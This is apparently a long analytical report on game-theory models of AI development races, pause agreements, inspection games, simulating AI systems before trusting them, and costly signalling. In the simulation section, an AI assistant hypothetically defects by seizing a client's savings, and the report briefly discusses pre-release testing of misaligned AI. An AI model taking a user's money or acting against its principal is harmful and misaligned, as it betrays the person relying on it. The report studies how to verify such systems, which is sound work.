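Only interim returns accumulate in this model. A country that has accelerated for nine rounds has no lead in the tenth, and the harm depends only on the speeds chosen in the round when AGI arrives. Accumulation can change which game the players are in. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 from a round in which both are reckless and only 1 from a round in which both are safe, so a single round contains no dilemma. Over the whole race, however, two safe players expect 59 each, while two reckless players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual recklessness is therefore worse for both if the accumulated risk exceeds 13%.

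### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which progress accumulates. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1.

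A disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as that firm gets further ahead of safety. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up.

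Advancing at full speed increases a firm's profit at rate α and reduces its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. Each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β if both race, and at g(α − β) if both keep pace with safety.

Fudenberg and Koh study two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on its position. When firms are level with each other and below the safety threshold, they race up to it and then advance with it at speed g. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they keep racing. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader waits for it, races a little further before waiting, or never waits, whichever gives the leader the highest payoff.

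The hazard may change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. If r is the rate at which firms discount the future, one unit of current profit is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both firms pace

1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard) if both firms race

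Pacing is worth more than racing if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, profits grow by 2% a year under pacing and 4% under racing, so pacing is better for both firms once the effective hazard exceeds 0.02 a year. The size of the profits doesn't affect this cutoff.

A second cutoff determines whether racing is an equilibrium. If both firms slow down to speed g, each loses (1 − g)α of profit growth from its own progress but regains (1 − g)β because its rival has slowed down too. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α. When the effective hazard is above that amount, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races would gain by slowing down briefly, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. This gives three regions:

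| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

In these equilibria, firms respond only to the current position, not to how they reached it. The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it is widest when a rival's progress hurts each firm's profits most.

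For example, let α be 0.10, β 0.06, g 0.5 and r 0.10 a year, which puts the cutoffs at 0.02 and 0.05. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the formulas give:

| Hazard per year | Value of pacing, in years of current profit | Value of racing | Equilibria | Longest wait for safety that level firms accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing | None |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 11.1 | Both | 2.6 years |
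| 0.06 | 12.5 | 8.3 | Pacing | 6.9 years |

The last column shows that the outcome depends on the starting point. At a hazard of 0.03, firms that are two years ahead of safety can agree to pause, but firms three years ahead keep racing because they would give up too much growth by pausing. Two industries with the same profits and dangers can therefore behave differently because the firms in one started to worry earlier.

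In the middle region, the outcome also depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm on the safety threshold has a small lead. If its rival would keep pace with safety after catching up, the leader does best to slow down. If the rival would race regardless, racing immediately is worth slightly more to the leader than slowing down until the rival catches up (0.3448 versus 0.3396 per unit of current profit).

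The model has no region like RAND's prisoner's dilemma. In the lowest region, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing. Wherever both would earn more by pacing, pacing can be an equilibrium, because each firm sees immediately if the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for a much wider class of profit functions, using a grim trigger, which is a threat to race forever if the other firm speeds up. The proof requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α, since otherwise the threat might not be credible.

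Racing in the lowest region could be good for the firms but terrible for the public, because the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses beyond their own into account.

The model also assumes that there are only two firms, that safety advances at a rate neither can influence, that development has no direct cost, and that profits follow an exponential formula, chosen to make the analysis easier. The assumptions about safety progress and development costs probably make pacing look harder than it is. A real firm that slowed down could move staff and computing power to safety research, and it would also save money if going faster costs more. The assumption that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is makes pacing look easier, because real developers may each believe that their own systems are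 still below it.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

AI companies often use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly races for the whole lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

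If the effective hazard is below the first cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. Above the second cutoff, it can hold at any lag. Between them, provided that the hazard never rises above the second cutoff, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the formulas give these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.022 | 10 months |
| 0.025 | 2.2 years |
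| 0.03 | 4.8 years |
| 0.04 | 12.5 years |

Most of these lags are long because a lead adds little to a firm's profit in this example. A firm that races secretly for a year gets ahead by half a year of full-speed work, which raises its profit by only 3% compared with being level. If α is 0.54 and β is 0.50 instead, the growth from joint racing is unchanged, but the same lead raises profit by 28%. The longest lag at a hazard of 0.03 then falls from 4.8 years to about six months.

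Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by hosting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models. The case for doing so may be stronger than their model implies, because a powerful system could be dangerous before its release.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, treats stopping as permanent. It begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

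In this model, danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when the last firm stops. If firms immediately see each other stop, no equilibrium takes the technology beyond the point where the hazard is at least as large as the percentage that further progress would add to a firm's profit if its rival stood still. The first firm to stop there knows that its rival will see it and will also prefer to stop. In Polborn's one-shot model, by contrast, maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium.

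Slow detection brings endless racing back as an equilibrium. In an example where profits grow exponentially and the hazard h is constant, this happens if news of a stop arrives at a rate below

rα / (h − α + β)

With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and h = 1, the rate is 1/15, so racing until disaster is an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. Even when detection is fast, the firms may go too far, because each would like the other to stop first. But under some further conditions, an upper bound on the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

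Faster detection can also do harm when the firms barely trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop. With the same numbers, two rational firms can still agree to stop on the same date if news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, because waiting for that news would be too dangerous. If the news is somewhat faster, each firm prefers to wait for it, so neither stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56.

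### Agreements between a leader and a laggard

In most real rivalries, one side is ahead, and an agreement has to suit both sides. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines a pact that needs no outside enforcement. In its model, two states accumulate discoveries over time. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. One discovery will turn out to be a transformative AI that ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one.

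Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the pact, both return to what they would have done without it, usually racing.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the gap is one, the laggard won't give up because its chance of winning is too good. If the gap is three or more, the leader won't keep sharing because it has too little to fear from a race. If ordinary AI advances are worth less, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because the laggard gives up or accepts the pact.

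Higher stakes can also make an agreement possible in Stafford and Trager's model, because they give the leader more reason to keep the laggard out of the race. When they cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. In RAND's models, by contrast, a larger advantage from coming first always makes restraint harder.

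Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. The leader's advantage grows as the payments continue, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to honour the agreement.

The pact can sometimes survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. If transformative AI is far off, or accidents are likely or costly, secret research may not be worth the expense and added danger to the laggard. This qualifies the lesson about observation delays, because how much monitoring an agreement needs depends on how much a cheat can gain before anyone notices.

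That gain can change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. At first the follower makes 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances. It has less to absorb as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a secret effort would close the same gap in 5.7 months, leaving the leader much less time to respond.

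In Gan's model, an agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As the time available to respond shrinks, more monitoring is needed. The results are:

| Conditions | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also commit to verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
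| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot hold at all |

All of these are shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. Gan's inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not measurements, so the exact months deserve little weight. The direction of the change is easier to believe, provided that computing power keeps growing. A pause that also limited the supply of new chips would slow that change. Gan also analyses one review date at a time, so the analysis doesn't show whether countries that expected the agreement to fail in month 19 would still honour it in month 18.

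### What changes when players can respond

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a single predicted outcome, but the repeated race has several. With the numbers used for RAND's model, permanent restraint and permanent racing are both equilibria. By the folk theorem for repeated games, players who care enough about the future can sustain many other patterns too, some of them unsafe. For example, Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Predicting what the players will do therefore requires evidence about their expectations, how quickly they can detect a change and how far the race has already gone.

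The conclusion that greater danger favours restraint holds up much better. In RAND's repeated game, a higher c makes a grim trigger more effective. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a higher hazard at every distance above safety can only widen the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrow the range for racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, greater danger brings forward the latest point at which firms stop, and in the exponential example it lets them tolerate slower detection. These models make different assumptions about timing, profits and whether a firm can resume after stopping, so the result is robust to those assumptions.

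This applies only to danger that comes from racing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a background risk has the same effect as a higher discount rate, because both make distant profits matter less. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher discount rate favours racing if the hazard builds up during the race, because it makes firms care less about later dangers.

Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.0036 for every year of racing, with the other numbers as before. The effective hazard is then 0.032, well above the 0.02 needed for pacing. A background risk of 6% a year lowers it to 0.022, and one of 12% lowers it to 0.017, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium. In Polborn's one-shot model, neither background risk would change the players' choices.

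## Paying to inspect or simulate another player

Rules and agreements usually depend on someone checking that others follow them. Checking costs money, and whoever pays for it can cut back when violations seem rarer. The political scientist George Tsebelis used a simple game to argue that harsher penalties therefore reduce checking and leave the number of violations unchanged. His conclusion would matter to anyone planning heavy fines for breaking an AI safety rule or treaty, but it depends on an assumption about marginal cost that is easy to miss in a game with two actions.

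### The inspection game

A firm can comply with a rule or violate it, and an inspector can inspect the firm or stay away. A violation gains the firm g if the inspector stays away and leaves it worse off by P if the inspector inspects. An inspection costs the inspector k and exposes any violation in time to prevent the harm. An undetected violation costs the inspector L, which is larger than k. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

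| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm violates** | −P, −k | g, −L |
| **Firm complies** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

If the firm complies, the inspector prefers not to inspect, but then the firm prefers to violate. If the firm violates, the inspector prefers to inspect, and then the firm prefers to comply. For any pair of actions, one of them would rather switch, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

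If the inspector inspects with probability q, the firm expects (1 − q)g − qP from violating and 0 from complying. These are equal when

q = g / (g + P)

If the firm violates with probability v, the inspector pays k by inspecting and expects to lose vL by staying away. These are equal when

v = k / L

The penalty P appears only in the formula for inspections. If L = 100, k = 20, g = 10 and P = 10, the inspector inspects half the time and the firm violates 20% of the time. Raising P to 90 cuts inspections to 10% of the time, but the firm still violates 20% of the time. This result doesn't require anyone to choose at random, because v can also be the share of violators among many firms.

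Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, derived this result for drivers who might speed and police who might patrol. He called the usual view of deterrence the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because it treats the police as part of nature. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, but a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat patrols that way, because the police respond to how people drive. Tsebelis accepted that a higher fine might reduce speeding in the short run, but expected the police to patrol less in response until speeding returned to its old level.

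He drew the same conclusion about welfare policies that make an honest life more attractive, and extended the argument to industrial regulation, economic sanctions and employee supervision. Only a change in the inspector's payoffs would reduce violations. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection from 20 to 10 cuts the violation rate from 20% to 10%.

As evidence, Tsebelis pointed out that researchers had not found a clear effect of penalties on crime. A 1978 review by Daniel Nagin had concluded that the data could not establish one. This is weak support, because an effect can exist without showing up clearly in such data. Tsebelis himself noted that legal systems tend to become stricter when crime rises, which would hide any deterrent effect.

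### When each extra inspection costs more

An inspector that can only inspect or not inspect can vary how often it inspects, but each inspection costs the same amount, k. If it inspects with probability q, its expected cost is kq, so the marginal cost of inspection is constant. This assumption is implicit in the model, but Tsebelis's result depends on it.

Now let the inspector choose what share q of many firms to inspect, at a total cost of C(q). If every firm violated and nobody inspected, the inspector would lose L. Inspecting slightly more firms prevents harm at a rate of vL, so the inspector stops where

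vL = C′(q)

The firms are still indifferent only when q = g/(g + P), so the violation rate is

v = C′(q) / L, at q = g / (g + P)

A higher penalty lowers q. If marginal cost rises with q, this reduces the inspector's marginal cost, so the inspector is willing to inspect at a lower violation rate. The table compares a constant marginal cost with a cost of 20q², whose marginal cost is 40q. This calculation and the other variations on the inspection game below are original to this report.

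| Penalty P | Inspection rate | Violation rate if inspection costs 20q | Violation rate if inspection costs 20q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 90 | 10% | 20% | 4% |

In the first row, the two inspectors spend different amounts, 10 and 5, but the violation rate is the same because the marginal cost is 20 for both. An unavoidable fixed cost, such as office rent, wouldn't change any figure in the table.

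The size of the effect depends on how steeply marginal cost rises. If marginal cost were 18 + 4q, raising the penalty from 10 to 90 would reduce violations only from 20% to 18.4%. A steep rise is plausible if an inspector visits the nearest or simplest sites first, or if only a few experts can do the work. Routine checks of similar sites are closer to Tsebelis's case of constant marginal cost. If marginal cost fell as inspections increased, the inspector would do best to alternate between inspecting everyone and inspecting no one. Its average cost would again rise in a straight line with the average number of inspections, and penalties would have no effect on violations.

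A more realistic model of the inspector breaks the result, but a more realistic model of the firm does not. Suppose the firm can choose how serious its violation is, while each inspection still costs k. The inspector is willing to inspect only some of the time if the expected harm equals k, so the firm's violation must still be just serious enough to cause that much expected harm, whatever the penalty.

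Tsebelis also argued that the result holds if the players are unsure of each other's payoffs, if they simply adopt whatever has worked better, and if there are several crimes to commit and police. This shows robustness only to the features he varied, and the first two variations leave the marginal cost of inspection constant.

Adding options can change that result. Suppose the inspector can cover none, half or all of the firms, at a cost of 0, 5 or 20 (20q² for coverage q). With a penalty of 5, average coverage must be two thirds, so the inspector alternates between half and all. Covering the second half costs an extra 15, which is worthwhile only if at least 30% of firms violate. With a penalty of 30, average coverage of one quarter is enough, so the inspector alternates between none and half. Covering the first half costs only 5, so violations fall to 10%. Raising the penalty to 90 does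 not reduce violations further.

This is a counterexample to Tsebelis's theorem about larger games. The theorem says that when one player's payoffs change, that player either switches to a different set of options or leaves its mixture unchanged. Here the firms choose between the same two options before and after the penalty rises, but they violate less often afterwards.

### The published replies

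In a 1990 exchange with Tsebelis, William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook questioned whether a one-shot game between two people was enough to analyse crime. Tsebelis's main criticism was that policy analysts treat law enforcement as a fixed probability when it is really another player's choice. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, thought this criticism had survived the commentaries on it. It is still a good criticism even if penalties do deter crime.

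Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) found in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the claim fails if the policymaker moves first. If both sides move at once, it holds only when the policymaker chooses from a list of separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough. The inspector with three levels of coverage illustrates both conditions. Raising the penalty from 30 to 90 has no effect because the inspector keeps alternating between the same two levels, but raising it from 5 to 30 has a large effect because the inspector switches to a different pair.

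Large changes in the fine can also matter in the original game with two actions. Suppose that a firm caught violating keeps its gain of 10 but pays a fine. If the fine is 5, the firm always violates, because it still profits when caught. A fine of 20 lowers the violation rate to 20%, but a fine of 100 doesn't lower it any further. A government that has only compared fines of 20 or more might wrongly conclude that fines are useless. If it has only seen the effect of raising the fine from 5 to 20, it might expect too much from raising it to 100.

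The model also assumes that the penalty affects only the violator. In practice, an inspector's employer may keep the fines or have to pay for the prisons. The next table uses a constant inspection cost of 20 again and adds the penalty to the inspector's payoff.

| Effect of a penalty on the inspector | Violation rate, P = 10 | Violation rate, P = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| The inspector receives P | 18% | 11% |
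| The inspector bears a cost of half of P | 21% | 36% |

Heavier penalties can reduce violations, increase them or leave them unchanged, depending on how they affect the inspector's payoff. Violations fall if the inspector collects the penalty, because it has more reason to inspect, but rise if it has to pay for the punishment, because heavier punishment then discourages inspections. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt the game with more detailed payoffs based on empirical studies of criminal justice, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

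According to *Encouraging compliance* (2014), standard theory implies that fines discourage violations but bonuses for compliance encourage them. This is another odd prediction, and it arises because the inspector pays the bonuses. If the inspector in the example must pay 20 to every compliant firm it inspects, inspections become less attractive and the violation rate rises from 20% to 33%. The same paper reports an experiment in which fines were effective.

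Researchers still try to explain away the penalty result. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines it using evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful behaviour spreads through a population.

### An inspector that commits first

If the inspector can commit to an inspection rate before the firm acts, the outcome changes even with constant marginal cost. The inspector announces a rate slightly above g/(g + P), which makes compliance the firm's best choice, so violations stop.

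| | Violation rate | Inspector's total loss, P = 10 | Inspector's total loss, P = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Inspector commits first | 0% | 10 | 2 |

The inspector's total loss includes both the cost of inspections and the harm from violations it misses. If the inspector and the inspected player move at the same time, a higher penalty doesn't help the inspector, because the harm from additional undetected violations cancels out the savings on inspections. If the inspector commits first, it keeps all of those savings, so a higher penalty lets it deter everyone while spending much less on inspections.

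Tsebelis argued that his equilibrium also applies when the players move in sequence. If the police patrolled more than his formula requires, he wrote, drivers would stop speeding and the police would then want to patrol less. But police who can still cut their patrols at that point have not committed to a patrol level. His main sequential example is economic sanctions, where the target country acts first and the other country then decides whether to punish it. If the second country sees what the target did and would rather punish a violation than ignore it, any penalty larger than the target's gain is enough to stop violations here too.

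Commitment is hard for the reason Tsebelis gave: once every firm complies, each inspection costs 20 and finds nothing, so an inspector with a tight budget will want to skip some. A law that fixes the number of inspections, or a public lottery that selects the sites, could make the announced rate much more credible than a private promise by the inspector would.

Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, found that when the inspector moves first, giving it stronger incentives to enforce the law increases violations. Rewards for catching violators could have this effect. Suppose P is 10 and the inspector earns a bonus of 150 for each violation it catches. If both sides move at once, the bonus makes inspection more attractive and lowers the violation rate from 20% to 8%. If the inspector commits first, the same bonus raises the violation rate, because the inspector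 does better by inspecting just under half the time, so that every firm violates and it can collect bonuses.

### Thieves and inspectors in a laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the prediction with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them then had 30 chances to steal from one another, while the other half acted as inspectors. In each round, the computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors, and each inspector could check one of the potential thieves.

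Each theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. An inspector spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it exposed a theft. Caught thieves kept the 5 points but lost 6 as a penalty in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some groups faced the light penalty first and others the heavy one, so Rauhut could separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of experience.

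In the mixed equilibrium, people steal half the time under both penalties, and inspectors check 83% of the time under the light penalty and 20% under the heavy one. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports that the heavy penalty reduced both thefts and inspections, with the stronger effect on theft. In preliminary estimates from the conference paper *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut, 2006), it lowered theft by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15, compared with predicted drops of 0 and 63.

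Tsebelis was therefore right that inspectors inspect less when penalties rise, but the drop was far too small to cancel the deterrent effect. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limited rationality. They simulated players who misjudge how others behave and players who sometimes choose at random, and concluded that people do both. Rising marginal cost cannot explain the result, because every inspection in the experiment cost 5 points.

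But the thieves may have been reasoning well. If inspectors checked half the time under both penalties, a thief would gain an average of 2 points per theft under the light penalty and lose 7.5 under the heavy one. Stealing less would then be a sensible response to inspectors who had been slow to adjust. Rauhut found that people learn slowly in this game. The experiment ran only 15 rounds at each penalty, so it is better evidence about the first effects of a new penalty than about where behaviour eventually settles.

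### Paying to simulate an AI

An inspector finds out what someone has done, but if a player is software, running a copy of it may show in advance what it will do. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other before choosing its own action.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble might have instructed the AI to defect by taking the whole $150,000. Alice can also pay c to simulate the AI and then trust it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

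| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates it first** | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium and Alice walks out. With it, there is also an equilibrium in which they usually do business. Let d be the probability that the AI defects. Alice expects 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts it blindly, and 25(1 − d) − c if she simulates it first. She is indifferent when

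d = c / 100

If a simulation costs $7,000, the AI defects 7% of the time. This is the k/L formula from the inspection game, where k is now the cost of a simulation, c, and L is the $100,000 that simulating saves Alice if the AI was going to defect.

Alice's own rate of simulation depends on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, and 150 by defecting if Alice doesn't simulate. It is indifferent if Alice trusts the AI blindly one time in six and simulates it the other five. The equilibrium holds for any cost up to $20,000, as these results from the same formulas show:

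| Cost of a simulation | Defection rate | How often Alice simulates | Alice's expected gain | Bobble's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 83% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| $20,000 | 20% | 83% | $0 | $25,000 |

Cheaper simulation makes the AI more trustworthy but does not lead Alice to simulate more often, and Alice receives all of the benefit. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Except at a limited number of costs where the type of equilibrium changes, the simulator's behaviour stays the same as the cost varies, while the other player's behaviour changes linearly. When the simulator simulates only some of the time, the value of the information it gets exactly equals the cost of simulating.

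As in the inspection game, the cost that matters here is the marginal cost. Suppose Alice has ten such investments to make. She could pay a programmer $7,000 for each simulation, or build her own test system for $40,000 and then pay $3,000 for each one. By this text's own calculation, the second method costs more on average, about $65,000 in total instead of $58,000. But it lowers the defection rate from 7% to 3%, because once the system exists, Alice saves only $3,000 each time she trusts blindly. After these costs, she expects to gain $172,500 instead of $162,500.

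Tsebelis's result also carries over to simulation. If Bobble had to pay a fine of $100,000 whenever a simulation exposed a planned defection, Alice would simulate half the time instead of 83%, and the AI would still defect 7% of the time. If the marginal cost rose as Alice simulated more, the fine would again reduce defection. Suppose she simulates a share s of many deals at a cost per deal of 4.2s², in thousands of dollars. Without a fine, the marginal cost at her usual rate of 83% is still $7,000, and the AI defects 7% of the time. With the fine, it defects 4.2% of the time. Copies of software are often cheap to run repeatedly, so constant marginal cost may be more realistic for simulations than for inspections by people, though less so if experts had to study each result.

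Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulation is always accurate. Suppose instead that it reveals a planned defection only 90% of the time. The defection rate then rises from 7% to 7.8%, and Alice simulates 93% of the time. But if the accuracy is below five sixths (about 83%), Bobble gains by defecting even if Alice always simulates, so Alice walks out. With the fine of $100,000, an accuracy of 50% is enough to deter him. A penalty can therefore determine whether the two do business even if it has no effect on the defection rate.

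### When simulation does not help

Even in the trust game, cheap simulation makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Alice may still expect the AI, Bobble, to defect and leave without simulating it, in which case Bobble has no reason to cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, a low enough simulation cost creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, but they do not prove that the players will reach it.

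In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. In the paper's example, each player picks a number, and the second pays the first if the numbers match. If the first player can simulate the second, the numbers will always match.

The ability to simulate can also hurt the player who has it. In another example, the simulator chooses up or down and the other player chooses left or right. The simulator's payoff is listed first.

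| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is the better choice for the second player whatever the first does, so the first chooses down and gets 2. If the second player expects the first to simulate it, it knows that the first will respond to left with down and to right with up. Left would then give the second player 1 and right would give it 2, so it chooses right, and the simulator gets only 1. The simulator would have been better off if everyone knew that it couldn't simulate.

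Simulation can hurt both players if their cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people could start a business that would earn each of them a profit of 100, and one of them would then protect her share with a password. If the other could cheaply simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so both would miss out on the profit.

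These differences matter for the race models. Kovařík and colleagues note that if simulation takes so little effort that the simulator always uses it, the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt disappears. In the stag hunt version of RAND's race, a country that knows its rival will foresee and match its pace would hold back. In Chicken, a player that always simulates ends up in the equilibrium it likes less. In the fishing game at a fuel cost of 1.5, the simulated crew would fish heavily and get 4.5, while the simulator would get 2. In a prisoner's dilemma, simulation doesn't change anything, for the same reason that verification alone doesn't.

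That last conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the simulator always makes the choice that is best for itself once it knows what the other will do, so it cannot promise to reward the other's restraint with its own. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their results. They also assume that only one side can simulate, that it can predict even the other's random choices, and that the AI it simulates is the one it will deal with and behaves the same way in the simulation. A company may also refuse to share its source code to protect trade secrets.

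*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies game theory to the testing of AI systems before release. It describes its models as toys. They leave out the cost of testing and how the AI's actions affect the tester, and they oversimplify how harmful actions are recognised. The paper calls for richer models with assumptions based on studies of real systems.

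It also warns against "over-updating", which here means changing one's beliefs about the world because of a result that holds only in the model. In one of its models, a large enough set of tests makes the harm from a misaligned AI as small as the tester likes. This result applies only where testers can recognise every harmful action, as the model assumes. Tsebelis (1990), *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, has correct algebra for the game with two actions, but its title makes the same mistake by presenting a result about inspectors with constant marginal costs as a fact about crime.

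## Why an expensive signal need not be a credible one

A player can try to show what it is like without waiting to be inspected, as an AI company does when it delays a release to prove that it takes safety seriously. Game theorists study such attempts with signalling games. One player, the signaller, knows its own type, for example whether it is trustworthy. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and decides whether to trust the signaller. Untrustworthy signallers want to be trusted too, so they will copy any signal if the trust it earns them is worth the burden of sending it. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it.

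Many people believe that a signal is credible because it is expensive. The best-known version of this idea is the handicap principle, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. He argued that a peacock's train is reliable evidence of a healthy bird because it is such a burden. In a later book, he and his co-author wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly" (quoted in Számadó, Zachar and Penn, *A general signalling theory*, 2025). Zahavi thought the principle applied to all communication, including human language and signals between cells (Penn and Számadó, *The Handicap Principle*, 2020).

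### What a dishonest sender would have to pay

Two sellers compete for customers who can't judge the quality of their machines. One builds its machines carefully and the other doesn't. Either seller gains 10 if customers believe it is careful. The table shows what happens if customers believe anyone who sends a given signal.

| Signal | Cost to the careful seller | Cost to the careless seller | Who sends it |
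|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising campaign | 9 | 9 | Both |
| Larger campaign | 11 | 11 | Neither |
| Warranty | 0 | 12 | Only the careful seller |
| Warranty and campaign together | 9 | 21 | Only the careful seller |
| Warranty with a tax credit of 1 | −1 | 11 | Only the careful seller |

The advertising campaign is expensive, but either seller would gain 1 by running it, so customers can't use it to tell the sellers apart. A campaign expensive enough to deter the careless seller would deter the careful one too. The warranty costs the careful seller nothing because its machines don't break, while the careless seller would spend 12 on repairs to gain 10. Customers can therefore trust the warranty even though the seller who offers it pays nothing. Adding the campaign would cost the careful seller 9 and tell customers nothing more. With the tax credit, the careful seller even profits from the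 signal itself.

Nobody pays the cost of 12 that keeps the warranty credible. Someone who recorded only what sellers spend on warranties would find a cost of zero and might conclude that the signal was worthless.

*The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2023) gives the example of a butterfly wing pattern that warns off predators. If the pattern costs toxic and edible butterflies the same, the edible ones can produce it too, as a bluff.

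### Signals that come in degrees

Most signals can vary in strength. Suppose the sellers can choose how many years their warranties last, and each year costs the careful seller 1 and the careless seller 4. A warranty of 2.5 years is just long enough to deter the careless seller, because it would pay 10 to gain 10. The careful seller pays 2.5 for that warranty. If each year cost the careful seller 3, it would have to pay 7.5 for the same warranty. If each year cost it 4, the same as the careless seller, buyers could not tell the two apart by any warranty length.

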